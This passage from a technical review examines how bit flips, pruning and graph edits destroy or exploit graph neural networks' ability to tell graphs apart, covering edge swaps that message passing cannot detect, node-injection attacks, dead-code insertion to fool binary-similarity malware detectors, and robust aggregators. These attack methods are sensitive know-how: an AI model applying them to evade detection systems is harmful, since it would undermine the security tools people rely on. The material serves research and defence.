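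Conversely, the network can merge nodes even when every layer has a ratio of 1. This happens on the triangle with an attached node when the first MLP computes z − 2, because the sum between the two layers gives nodes a and b the same value. The ratio compares only each MLP's inputs and outputs, so it misses collisions in the aggregation. The paper's Lemma 1 also omits these collisions.

The subdivision ratio measures how much a layer splits up the nodes of a graph. It is the number of distinct node vectors after the layer divided by the number before it, averaged over the dataset. The corresponding ratio for the WL test counts colours instead of vectors. On the five-node path, the test starts with one colour and has two after round 1 and three after round 2, so its ratios are 2 and 1.5. A network with a constant first layer has ratios of 1 and 2. The product of the two ratios is 3 for the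 test and 2 for the network.

Kummer and colleagues state that the network's product cannot exceed that of the WL test. This is true for a single graph, but damage can raise the product when it is calculated from averages over several graphs. Suppose a dataset consists of a three-node path and a square with one diagonal. The WL test splits each into two colours in round 1 and no further, so its averages are 2 and 1, with a product of 2. A network with min(z, 3) in layer 1 splits the path in that layer but the square only in layer 2, so its averages are both 1.5, with a product of 2.25.

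### What the counts show

Networks with ReLU lost expressivity most easily. As the theory predicts, sign flips harmed them even in layers before the last. Exponent flips in the last layer reduced expressivity for every architecture, dataset and activation function. In earlier layers, they reduced it only with ReLU and SiLU, neither of which is injective.

The losses with sigmoid networks are probably due to rounding, since the sigmoid itself is injective. If nearly all the weights leading into a sigmoid shrink to around 10^(−20), its output differs from 0.5 by far too little for a 32-bit number to represent, so graphs whose exact outputs differ get the same computed output.

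Kummer and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations, which compare how two quantities rank the results. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they show no tendency to agree or disagree.

| Quantity | Correlation with lost expressivity | Known before an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the unique mapping ratio | 0.52 | No |
| Drop in the subdivision ratio | 0.74 | No |
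| Homophily (first-layer flips) | 0.099 | Yes |
| Feature dimension (first-layer flips) | −0.088 | Yes |

The correlation of 0.52 partly supports the injectivity account. Its square implies that lost injectivity explains about 27% of the variation in the ranking by lost expressivity. Some of this correlation may reflect only the amount of damage, since flipping 95% of the bits instead of 1% should lower both injectivity and expressivity, whether or not one causes the other. The Pearson correlation, which tests for a straight-line relationship, was significant only for flips in the first layer.

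The correlation of 0.74 between subdivision and expressivity is less informative than it looks, because subdivision counts distinct node vectors and expressivity counts distinct sums of those same vectors. Resilience was not generally linked to how finely the WL test itself divides a dataset, although the graph-level bound gives reason to expect a link.

Homophily and feature dimension are too weakly correlated with the damage to guide a design. Each accounts for about 1% of the variation, and neither had a significant effect in deeper layers. Both correlations have signs that agree with the bounds, and Kummer and colleagues report them as highly significant. But homophily and feature dimension are properties of datasets, and there are only ten of those, half of them chemical. Repeating the runs on the same ten cannot show whether homophily itself affects the damage or something that tends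 to accompany it does.

Kummer and colleagues advise practitioners to change the features and to replace ReLU with SiLU. The results support the second recommendation better, but mainly as a defense against sign flips, since exponent flips in early layers harmed SiLU networks too.

These results do not show what IBFA does to a network. IBFA ruined a GIN with about 33 flips, whereas flipping 1% of that network's bits would take 151,000. In a small layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, 1% is only about 10 sign bits, but it is 82 exponent bits or 236 mantissa bits. The experiment also used untrained floating-point networks and did not search for the most harmful flips. Kummer and colleagues did not run IBFA on a trained int8 network and then count the graphs it could no longer separate, which would settle whether IBFA's damage comes from collisions.

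### Graphs that differ by almost nothing

Two vectors count as different if they are distinguishable in 32-bit arithmetic, which has a precision of 1.19 × 10^(−7), the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number. Kummer and colleagues added no further tolerance because too little is known about how rounding errors build up in these networks. A classifier may need a much larger difference to give two graphs different labels.

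Even an undamaged injective network can map different inputs to nearly identical outputs. The multisets {{0.001, 0.005, 0.006}} and {{0.002, 0.003, 0.007}} have the same sum and the same sum of squares. If a layer applies a sigmoid to each element and adds up the results, both totals are about 1.503. They differ by less than 10^(−9), which is over a hundred times smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size.

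Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measure how quickly such differences vanish. A function f is lower-Hölder with exponent α if there is a constant c above zero such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≥ c · d(x, y)^α

for all inputs x and y, where d is the distance between them. If α is 1, the function is lower-Lipschitz, and the outputs approach each other no faster than in proportion to the inputs. If α is 3, halving the distance between two inputs can reduce the difference between their outputs to an eighth. ReLU sums always have some exact collisions, so Davidson and Dym require the inequality only on average over random weights, separately for each pair of inputs.

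The exponent 3/2 for ReLU can be derived from the multisets {{−ε, ε}} and {{−2ε, 2ε}}. Suppose a layer sums ReLU(x − b) over the elements, with a random b. If b is outside the interval from −2ε to 2ε, every element lies on the same linear piece of ReLU, so the two sums are equal. If b is inside, the sums typically differ by an amount proportional to ε. The interval has length 4ε, so b lands in it with probability proportional to ε. The mean squared difference is therefore proportional to ε · ε² = ε³, and its square root to ε^(3/2).

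Smooth activations such as sigmoid and SiLU do worse. Some pairs of multisets with up to n elements agree in their first n − 1 moments (the sum, the sum of squares and so on), and for these pairs the difference shrinks at least as fast as ε^n. For whole networks, Davidson and Dym use the Tree Mover's Distance, which compares two graphs by how much the unfolding trees of one must change to become those of the other.

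| Aggregation | Exponent for multisets of up to n elements | Three-layer network | Five-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with ReLU | 3/2 | at least 3 | at least 4 |
| Sum with a smooth activation | at least n | at least 16 | at least 64 |
| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sorting method turns each neighbour's vector into a single number, sorts these numbers and adds them up with a different weight for each rank. It requires the maximum neighbourhood size in advance because it pads smaller neighbourhoods to that size.

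Davidson and Dym then trained classifiers on pairs of trees that the WL test separates in three rounds but that sum-based networks map to almost the same point. GIN, GCN and GAT were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, while the sorting network reached 100%. Davidson and Dym built these trees to be as hard as possible, and the gap is much smaller on ordinary datasets. On the chemical dataset NCI1, the sorting network reached 83.6% and GIN 82.7%, with standard deviations of about 1.8 points.

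These results complicate the advice to replace ReLU with a smooth activation. A smooth activation is less vulnerable to sign flips, but in the worst case it leaves a much smaller difference between graphs, which a smaller disturbance may be enough to hide.

A network is bi-Lipschitz if, for fixed positive constants c and C, the distance between its outputs for any two graphs is between c and C times the distance between the graphs. Sum-based networks are never bi-Lipschitz, even when they are injective. *FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first message-passing network that is. This network also projects the neighbours' vectors to numbers and sorts them, then treats the sorted list as a step function from 0 to 1 and records how strongly that function matches cosine waves of various frequencies. It stores the number of neighbours in a separate entry, so it needs no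 padding.

For a fixed graph structure, the output is piecewise linear in the node features, and one can replace the graph distance with a piecewise linear one with bounded distortion. The proof uses both facts, because if two such functions are zero in exactly the same places on a bounded region, their ratio stays between two positive constants. In tests of carrying a signal across a graph, the network was 100% accurate at distances of up to 15 steps, but its performance declined beyond 20.

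*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) accordingly defines expressivity by how far apart outputs are as well as whether they differ. But the guarantee is of limited use against an attacker, because it holds for almost every choice of weights and an attacker can pick one of the exceptions. Sverdlov and colleagues also do not calculate how small c may be. An attacker can make c smaller without causing any exact collision. IBFA's objective rewards this, and a count at machine precision would show no loss.

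### Pruning before training

After bit flips, accuracy may drop only because the classifier receives values unlike those it was trained on. Pruning a network before training avoids this problem because the classifier learns from the damaged network's outputs. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Gambling* (Kummer, Moustafa et al., 2025) used this approach to test whether networks that separate fewer graphs before training also predict less accurately afterward.

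Kummer and colleagues started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large random network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can be trained to match the whole. They randomly set between 10% and 90% of the weights to zero in GINs and GCNs with two to four layers, then trained the remaining weights for 250 epochs. They did 13,500 training runs on the same ten datasets as in the bit flip experiment. A pruned network counted as a winning ticket if its test accuracy was less than 0.05 below that of the unpruned network.

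At a given pruning rate, networks that separated more graphs before training were more likely to be winning tickets, except at the highest rates. Up to 80% pruning, the highly expressive GINs outperformed the unpruned ones, while the less expressive GINs did not match them. Training rarely restored lost expressivity. Of the networks that separated fewer than half of the graphs before training, 3% separated at least half afterwards. For other thresholds, the share ranged from 0% to 4%.

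This is better evidence that expressivity matters for accuracy than the collapse under IBFA, but it is still a correlation. Each network's width depended on the number of input features, so datasets with few node labels had narrow networks. Pruning a narrow network is more likely to make it unable to tell some graphs apart, but it also leaves fewer weights, which could lower accuracy by itself.

Training tended to reduce expressivity further, most noticeably in lightly pruned networks, which were generally the most likely to predict well. A network can therefore stop separating many graphs and remain accurate, presumably because it merges graphs with the same label. In the bit flip experiment, untrained networks may therefore start out separating more graphs than the trained networks an attacker would face.

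Kummer and colleagues explain the benefit of expressive starting weights through gradient diversity, which is the sum of the squared sizes of the individual graphs' gradients divided by the squared size of their sum. For two gradients of equal size, it is 1/2 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Identical node vectors tend to make gradients line up, which lowers diversity, and lower diversity tends to go with slower training.

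However, the explanation does not work for the pairs that matter most. Suppose two graphs have the same structure and node vectors but opposite labels, and the network gives both a probability of 0.5. Their gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Gradient diversity is therefore infinite, but the network learns nothing about how to separate the two graphs.

### Connections that training cannot replace

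Random pruning usually leaves a wide layer injective. Suppose each weight has probability ρ of being pruned, the layer has m outputs, and it receives N different inputs, any two of which differ in at least k positions. With random real weights and an injective activation, Kummer and colleagues prove that the layer stays injective with probability at least

1 − (N(N − 1)/2) · ρ^(km).

With 100 inputs, 32 outputs, k = 1 and half the weights pruned, the chance of a collision is at most about one in a million. With 90% pruned, the bound guarantees nothing for 32 outputs, but for 128 outputs it guarantees injectivity with a probability of 99.3%. Random pruning can merge two inputs that differ in one position only if it removes all m connections from that position, which is unlikely in a wide layer, but an attacker can target those connections directly.

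Kummer and colleagues call a set of pruned connections critical if no choice of the remaining weights lets the network perform as well as the original. Their example is thalidomide, a drug with two forms that have the same atoms and bonds but are arranged differently in space. One of the forms harms embryos. If the node features record the arrangement, the two molecular graphs differ only in those features. Pruning every connection that carries this difference would leave the network unable to distinguish the two forms, however long it trains.

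Lemma 3.5 is meant to state this in general, but the printed condition is wrong. According to the lemma, if two graphs have the same structure but different features, and the first layer gives both the same result when every surviving weight is replaced by 1, then no other weights can separate them. Ethanol and ethanethiol, which Kummer and colleagues also mention, are a counterexample. They differ in only one atom, which is oxygen in ethanol and sulfur in ethanethiol. With one-hot features and nothing pruned, a layer whose weights are all 1 only counts atoms, so it gives the same result for both molecules, but a weight of 1 for oxygen and 2 for sulfur separates them.

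The conclusion does hold if pruning has removed every connection from the input positions in which the two graphs differ, which in this example are those for oxygen and sulfur. The molecules then get the same node vectors in every layer, but a readout that includes the initial features, like the one in GIN, can still tell them apart.

The study also gives a formula for the accuracy lost through such merging. If a dataset has C equally common classes and I different graphs, and the network confuses U of these with at least one other, the maximum accuracy is supposed to be

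1 − (1 − 1/C) · U/I.

With two classes and a fifth of the graphs confused, the formula gives a maximum of 90%. It assumes that the merged graphs are spread evenly across the classes, which can make the maximum far too low. For MUTAG after one round of the WL test, it gives 66%, while Zopf calculated 95.7% from the actual labels.

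## Attacks that edit the graph instead of the weights

An attacker who can edit graphs but not weights can only exploit collisions that the network already has, by changing a graph that the network handles well into one that it confuses with another. Each edit harms only the graph it changes.

### Moving inputs into an existing collision

Suppose a node v has two neighbours with the values 1 and 3, each connected only to v. The attacker attaches a copy of each neighbour to v, which leaves the mean over v's neighbours at 2. The WL test separates the two versions of v after one round, since one has two neighbours and the other has four. A network that only averages over neighbours gives v the same vector in both versions at any depth, because the copies, like the originals, are connected only to v.

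In a larger graph, copying only some nodes would change the proportions of neighbours around the others. The attacker can avoid this by replacing every node with two copies and joining each copy of u to each copy of v wherever u and v shared an edge. Carbon monoxide, for example, becomes a ring C–O–C–O. Every neighbourhood doubles, so every mean stays the same in every layer. The output of a readout that averages the node vectors also stays the same, but the output of one that sums them doubles.

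For a GCN, which includes a node's own vector in its weighted sum, the attacker must also join the two copies of each node. This doubles d + 1 for every node of degree d. Each weight 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)) then halves while the number of terms doubles, so all node vectors stay the same.

A sum avoids this collision, but the MLP applied after it may cause others. For example, suppose a GIN has ε = 0, the feature 1 at every node, and a first MLP that computes min(z, 5). Node u is the centre of a star with two leaves, and node v is the centre of a star with three. If the attacker attaches three more leaves to each centre, the sums at u and v rise from 3 and 4 to 6 and 7, and the MLP maps both to 5.

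| Node | Neighbours | Sum in layer 1 | Output of layer 1 | Sum in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u before the edit | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| v before the edit | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| u after the edit | 5 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| v after the edit | 6 | 7 | 5 | 17 |

The WL test still separates u from v after the edit, but layer 1 no longer does. As with bit flips, a later layer can separate the nodes again, and here layer 2 does so with the sums 15 and 17. The collision reaches the output if layer 2 has a ceiling too. With min(z, 12), the two nodes have the values 7 and 10 before the edit, and both have the value 12 after it.

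Rounding can make an injective function return the same value for all sufficiently large inputs. The sigmoid is injective, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns exactly 1 for both 20 and 21. If the first layer applied a sigmoid directly to the sum, adding 17 edges to each centre would be enough to give u and v the same output.

Tests on a dataset whose nodes have at most four neighbours would not reveal the ceiling of min(z, 5). To resist an attacker who edits graphs, a layer has to distinguish all the inputs the attacker can produce, which can far outnumber those in the data.

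### Edits that no choice of weights can detect

Better weights would remove the ceiling in the last example, but they cannot help if the WL test cannot distinguish the edited graph from the original. For example, in a hexagon with nodes numbered 1 to 6 in order, replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 1–3 and 4–6 produces two separate triangles. The number of triangles rises from zero to two, but every message-passing network of the kind described so far returns the same output as before.

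The same kind of swap works in many other graphs. Suppose the attacker removes the edges a–b and c–d and adds a–d and c–b. If a and c share a stable WL colour, and b and d also share one, each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another of the same colour, so no node's colour changes in any round. In the hexagon, a, b, c and d are nodes 3, 4, 6 and 1.

The condition is weaker for a network with k layers. Its node vectors depend on at most k rounds of colours, so it is enough for the colours to match after k − 1 rounds. Take a path of nine nodes numbered in order, remove the edges 3–4 and 6–7, and add 3–7 and 4–6. This leaves a path of six nodes and a triangle. The WL test separates the old graph from the new one in round 4, but a three-layer network cannot, whatever its weights. An attacker can therefore find collisions between WL-separable graphs in a shallow network without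 knowing its weights. Such swaps are scarcer when nodes have detailed features, because fewer nodes then share a colour.

Checks for suspicious edits may miss these swaps. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced Nettack, treats edits as unnoticeable if they preserve the graph's degree distribution and the features that usually occur together. The hexagon swap leaves every node's degree and features unchanged.

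### Over-robustness

A network should change its prediction when an edit to the graph changes the correct answer. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call a network over-robust if it keeps its old prediction in that case. Researchers who study robustness usually test whether the prediction stays the same after an edit, which is the wrong goal for such edits.

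Their definition uses a reference classifier g that gives the correct answer, and the network f must agree with g on the original graph. An edited graph is an adversarial example if f changes its answer and g does not, and an over-robust example if g changes its answer and f does not. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples because its prediction never changes. But if its prediction was right for the original graph, it is over-robust to every edit that changes the correct answer. A message-passing network that has learned to report no triangles for the hexagon is also over-robust to the hexagon swap.

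Gosch and colleagues generated random graphs with 1,000 nodes in two classes. A node had on average about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other. Because they knew the probabilities used to generate the graphs, they could compute which class was more likely for a newly added node and treat that as the correct answer. In one setting, the features alone allowed 68.4% accuracy, and the features and edges together allowed 91.7%. In that setting, adding one edge to the other class changed the more likely class for 9.1% of the test nodes, and adding four changed it for 66.6%. Adding as many edges as the node originally had, plus two, changed it for 99.4%. Tests that allow this many edits and count every unchanged prediction as a success therefore reward some wrong answers.

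They then measured how much of a network's apparent robustness was over-robustness. Suppose the network keeps its prediction for a node through four added edges, but the node's correct class changes with the third. Only the first two edits count as genuine robustness, so half of the apparent robustness is over-robustness. For a GCN on graphs with less informative features, the share was 30.3% when the added edges led to nodes with similar features, and 11.4% against Nettack, which chooses edits more effectively.

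Over-robustness does not imply a collision. If an edit lowers the probability of the old class from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction stays the same, but the network's output still differs between the two graphs. Factors other than the aggregation may also contribute to over-robustness. The GCN's share fell from 30.3% to 20.9% when Gosch and colleagues combined it with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges. An ordinary GCN does not receive those labels as input.

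Real graphs have no reference classifier, so the evidence for over-robustness on them is indirect. On the citation network Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for a node with one neighbour stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust. They also prove that a classifier that always chooses the most likely class has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples when the reference classifier is equally good, so accuracy does not require over-robustness. It is not known whether common graph networks are expressive enough to represent such a classifier.

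Dong and Qin (2026) found in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* that training can make the problem worse for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that still connects all nodes, and the network has to label each edge as inside or outside the tree. If an attacker attaches a new subgraph through a single edge, the labels of the original edges cannot change, because no cycle passes through both old and new edges. Two connecting edges can create such a cycle. For example, suppose an edge of weight 9 joins nodes a and b, and the attacker adds a detour between them with edge weights 0.2, 4 and 0.5. The edge of weight 9 is the heaviest on the new cycle, so it can no longer be in the tree.

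Dong and Qin trained networks to keep their predictions under single-edge attachments and then tested them on two-edge attachments that do change a label.

| Network | Training | Wrong changes after single-edge attachments | Response to two-edge attachments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% |
| Graph transformer | For invariance | 0.52–2.02% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Message-passing network | Ordinary | 8.30% | 82.5% |
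| Message-passing network | For invariance, moderate penalty | 7.29% | 75.1% |

A network responds if it changes its prediction for the edge whose label changed. The graph transformer, in which all nodes can exchange information directly, became more stable but also ignored more of the attachments that mattered. The message-passing network responded less often, with little gain in stability. Accuracy on unedited graphs of the training size hardly changed for either network, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the loss. When Dong and Qin instead lowered the weight of an existing edge so that it entered the tree, the trained transformers still responded in about 99.5% of cases, so the networks had learned to disregard attached material in particular.

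### Counting subgraphs beyond the WL test

The hexagon swap works because message-passing networks cannot count triangles, although more expressive architectures can in theory. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) attacked two of these architectures, PPGN and I²-GNN, to find out how much of that ability trained models retain. PPGN can count patterns of three nodes and matches a stronger test that colours triples of nodes. I²-GNN runs message passing separately on many subgraphs and can count patterns of four nodes.

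Campi and colleagues generated 5,000 graphs of 30 nodes, each divided into three communities, and trained every network five times from different random starting weights. A GIN trained on the same task miscounted triangles by an average of 2.6 per graph, compared with 0.014 for PPGN and 0.007 for I²-GNN. The attack could add or delete up to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the average number of edges. If the communities were equally large, a graph had about 70 edges, so these budgets range from one edit to about 18.

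Since an edit can change the true count, the attack has to update it after every step. Adding or removing an edge between i and j affects only patterns that contain both nodes. These lie close to i, so the attack can recount there and add the difference to the old total. For triangles, it only needs to recount among i and its neighbours. If it adds the edge 1–3 to the hexagon, for instance, it checks only nodes 1, 2, 3 and 6, where the count rises from zero to one.

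An attack succeeds if the network's output for the original graph rounds to the true count, its output for the edited graph does not round to that graph's true count, and the error more than doubles. Suppose a graph has 20 triangles, the network returns 20.1, and the edits raise the true count to 23. An output of 23.2 would still be correct, but an output of 21.8 would make the attack successful, because it rounds to 22 and the error has grown from 0.1 to 1.2. The third condition excludes graphs on which the network was nearly wrong before the edits.

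At each step, the search makes the edit that increases the error most. One stricter version allows only edits that leave the count unchanged, and another allows only edits that preserve the same copies of the pattern. The table gives the area under the curve of success rate against budget, as a share of the maximum. A value of 1 would mean that every attack succeeded even with the smallest budget.

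| Allowed edits | Network | Triangle | Square | Square with one diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | PPGN | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Any | I²-GNN | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Count unchanged | PPGN | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Count unchanged | I²-GNN | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Same copies of the pattern | PPGN | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Same copies of the pattern | I²-GNN | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The theory guarantees PPGN's ability to count only for three-node patterns, so its failures on squares reveal no gap between theory and training. The relevant results are PPGN's 0.18 on triangles and I²-GNN's 0.88 and 0.72 on the four-node patterns. I²-GNN could have learned to count those patterns, but its trained weights work mainly on graphs like those in the training set. Many of the edited graphs that fooled one I²-GNN also fooled others trained from different starting weights, so the failures are not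 specific to one training run.

In the definition that Campi and colleagues use, an architecture can count a pattern if, for any two graphs with different counts, some choice of weights separates them. The choice may differ from pair to pair, and an expressivity theorem does not guarantee that training will find it. A trained network may therefore give the same output for graphs that its architecture could separate, and an attacker may be able to reach these collisions by editing the graph, without changing the weights. Anyone measuring what a bit flip attack destroys should first check which graphs the trained network could separate.

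However, the attack maximises the counting error and does not look for collisions. Outputs of 20.1 and 21.8 are wrong but different. When the count stays the same, the attack succeeds only if the output changes, which means the network has separated two graphs that should have received the same answer. The high success rates in the lower rows of the table therefore show ordinary fragility, which is the opposite of over-robustness.

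A second experiment comes closer to testing the graph vectors. Campi and colleagues trained the networks on sparse random graphs with ten nodes and tested them on dense ones. I²-GNN's average error in counting squares rose from 0.035 to 2.16, whereas a network trained on the dense graphs had an error of 0.028. Retraining only the final MLP on the dense graphs reduced the error to 0.19. They conclude that the graph vectors separate graphs less than the theory allows. But it could also be that graphs with different counts always have different vectors, and a small MLP cannot compute the counts from them.

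### Attacks that drive representations apart

Most attacks on graphs make edits that change the network's output but not the correct answer. They exploit a network that is too sensitive to edits, whereas a collision attack needs one that is not sensitive enough. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), for example, chooses edges that increase the distance between a node's GIN vector and those of its original neighbours, relative to its distance from those of its new neighbours.

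The same aim is explicit in the attack that Kohli and Sikdar (2026) present in *PEANUT*. The attacker injects new nodes into the graph and chooses their edges so as to

maximise ‖Z_p − Z‖²

where Z contains the vectors of the original nodes before the attack and Z_p their vectors afterwards. IBFA, by contrast, minimises a distance between outputs. The attacker sees the node vectors once and needs neither weights nor gradients, but the injected edges can have fractional weights.

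Kohli and Sikdar derive the best edges for injected nodes in a simplified GCN with two layers and no activation function. Injected nodes whose features are all zero act only as relays. In the first layer, an injected node collects values from the real nodes, and in the second it sends the total back along the same edges. Suppose three real nodes have the values 3, 0 and 4 after their features are multiplied by the network's weights, and the squared weights of the injected edges may add up to at most 1. With edge weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the relay collects 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5 and returns 3, 0 and 4, a squared change of 25. Three equal edge weights would give only about 16.3. In general, the best edge weights are proportional to the leading eigenvector of HHᵀ, where H holds the values of all nodes. An attacker who does not know the network's weights uses Z in place of H.

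On Cora, injecting 135 nodes, or 5% of the graph's size, lowered the simplified GCN's accuracy by 41.6 percentage points from a baseline of 86.9%. Random edge weights lowered it by 33.3 points, so the eigenvector accounts for only part of the damage. When the attacker could write directly into the network's normalised table of edge weights, injecting just two nodes lowered accuracy by 59.2 points.

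Accuracy alone reveals little about how the attack produced that last result. Accuracy fell to 27.7%, and the macro F1 score, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the seven classes, fell to 6.2%. A network would get these scores by assigning every node to one class that contains 27.7% of the nodes. The scores on PubMed, which has three classes, fit the same pattern. The way the relays work may explain this. They send every node the same set of class scores, multiplied by that node's edge weight. If this contribution is large enough, it outweighs everything else and every node gets the same predicted class. The attack was designed to push vectors away from their old positions, but it appears to have made all the predictions equal, even though the vectors can still differ in length.

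The attack depends on software that accepts any table of edge weights without checking it, and Kohli and Sikdar say that filtering the input would prevent the worst effects.

### Attacks that bring representations together

No published attack appears to optimise edge edits so that a network gives the same vector to two graphs that the WL test separates. Such an attack could combine the step-by-step search of Campi and colleagues with IBFA's objective, and run the WL test after each edit to confirm that the graphs still differ. Near-collisions of this kind exist among the trees that Davidson and Dym constructed, which GIN could not learn to classify. But they built those trees by hand, and the paired trees differ in their leaf features, not their edges.

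The closest match is *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which studies input changes that GNNs are insensitive to. The method starts from random features or random edges and adjusts them until a chosen layer produces nearly the same vectors as it does for a reference graph. With the edges fixed and the first layer of a GIN as the target, it produced features for Cora whose cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.104, yet the network predicted the same class as before for 97.1% of the nodes. The WL test would separate these inputs immediately because their initial labels differ.

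Such features are easy to find because the layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. A node in Cora has 1,433 features, so a layer that reduces them to 64 numbers leaves at least 1,369 independent directions in which small changes barely affect its output. In the experiments, wider layers and adversarial training both reduced the problem.

Changing only the edges worked less well. For GCN and ChebNet, the search ended with graphs that were almost identical to the reference by a similarity measure based on WL colours, yet only about 80% of the predicted classes matched. On the graphs tested, the search did not find different graphs that these networks cannot tell apart. Such graphs do exist for a GCN, which cannot distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles if all nodes have the same features, so Xu, Jiang and colleagues go too far when they take the result as a sign that there are none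 for these networks.

In software security, an attacker may want a malicious function to resemble a harmless one. Some tools represent each function as a control-flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of instructions and whose edges are possible jumps, and compare functions by the vectors that a graph network computes from these graphs. The attacker therefore has a reason to make different graphs look alike to the network. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* by inserting instructions into branches that never run, which left the program's behaviour unchanged.

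| Target network | Made to resemble a chosen function | Made to look unlike its original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 36.6% | 53.89% |
| GMN | 59.68% | 93.81% |

Each figure is the success rate of the best attack in that case. For both networks, making two functions look more similar was harder than making them look less similar. An attack succeeded if it passed a similarity threshold, so the vectors did not have to be equal. Capozzi and colleagues did not check whether the WL test separated the graphs. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) describes attacks with the same aim on the same two networks.

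*Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) describes a more recent method that does not need collisions. The attacker adds unreachable blocks to the malicious function until its control-flow graph has the same structure as the target's, so even an injective network could not tell the two graphs apart by their structure.

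## Robust aggregators that merge neighbourhoods on purpose

An aggregator that ignores unusual neighbours limits what an attacker can achieve by adding edges, but it also merges neighbourhoods that differ only in such neighbours. Suppose a node's neighbours have the values {{1, 1, 2}} and an attacker adds one with the value 100. The sum rises from 4 to 104 and the mean from 1.33 to 26, while the median rises only from 1 to 1.5. However, {{1, 1, 2}} and {{1, 1, 9}} both have the median 1, so a median aggregator merges them even if the 9 is genuine and matters for the prediction.

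### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point. For a multiset of n elements, it is m/n, where m is the smallest number of elements that an attacker must replace to push the output arbitrarily far. For the sum, the mean and the maximum, one element is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n and approaches zero as the multiset grows. For the median, m is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, so the breakdown point approaches 1/2. No aggregator that shifts along with its inputs can do better in the limit, because once half of the elements are false, it is impossible to tell from the multiset which half is genuine.

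An attacker who adds edges enlarges the multiset instead of replacing elements, but the median still breaks down only when at least half of the elements are false. After two additions, the multiset {{1, 1, 2, 100, 100}} has median 2. A third makes half of the elements false, and the median jumps to 51.

### The soft medoid

Node vectors usually have many entries and no natural order, so a network cannot simply take their median. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, started instead from the medoid, the element with the smallest total distance to all the others. Selecting a single element is awkward in training, because only that element receives a gradient. Their soft medoid therefore takes a weighted average in which central elements count most:

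t(X) = Σ sᵢ · xᵢ, with sᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−D_q/T)

Dᵢ is the total distance from xᵢ to the other elements, and the sum in the denominator runs over all elements q. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. As T approaches 0, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows, it approaches the mean.

In {{1, 1, 2, 100}}, the total distance is 100 for each of the three genuine elements and 296 for the outlier. At T = 1, the outlier's weight is e^(−196) times that of a genuine element, so the result is 1.33, the mean of the genuine elements.

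| Aggregator | {{1, 1, 2}} | {{1, 1, 2, 100}} | {{1, 1, 9}} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 104 | 11 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 26 | 3.67 |
| Median | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Soft medoid, T = 1 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.001 |
| Soft medoid, T = 100 | 1.33 | 5.76 | 3.53 |

Geisler and colleagues proved that the soft medoid has the same breakdown point as the median at every finite temperature. For example, if all genuine elements are 0 and all false ones are p, the weight of a false element divided by that of a genuine one is exp(−(g − f) · p/T), where g and f are the numbers of genuine and false elements. If g is larger than f, this ratio shrinks exponentially as p grows, so the false elements cannot move the average arbitrarily far.

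The temperature affects how much damage an attacker can do below the breakdown point. With T = 100, the most harmful value to add to {{1, 1, 2}} is about 57, which moves the result to 6.9. With T = 1,000, a value near 570 moves it to about 56. The breakdown point guarantees only that the maximum damage is finite.

Unlike the median, the soft medoid rarely produces exact collisions in exact arithmetic. At T = 1, however, the soft medoids of {{1, 1, 30}} and {{1, 1, 40}} differ from 1 by less than 10^(−11), so both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Raising the temperature T separates such neighbourhoods better but also gives outliers more influence.

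### Certified results from 2020

Geisler and colleagues built the soft medoid into a GCN by multiplying the weight it gives each neighbour by the usual edge weight. The theorem then requires the attacker's edges to carry less than half of the total weight. This gives little protection to a node with one neighbour, because its aggregation has only two inputs, its own vector and its neighbour's. They therefore added graph diffusion, which gives each node weighted links to many nodes in its wider surroundings.

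They measured robustness without choosing a particular attack by using randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph, takes the most frequent answer, and calculates how many edge changes provably cannot alter that answer. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network alone. The table gives their results on the citation network Cora ML.

| Network | Certificate score for added edges | Average number of added edges certified | Clean accuracy |
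|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| GCN with diffusion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 83.5% |
| Median of each entry, with diffusion | 0.32 | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| Medoid with diffusion | 0.51 | 0.73 | 72.4% |
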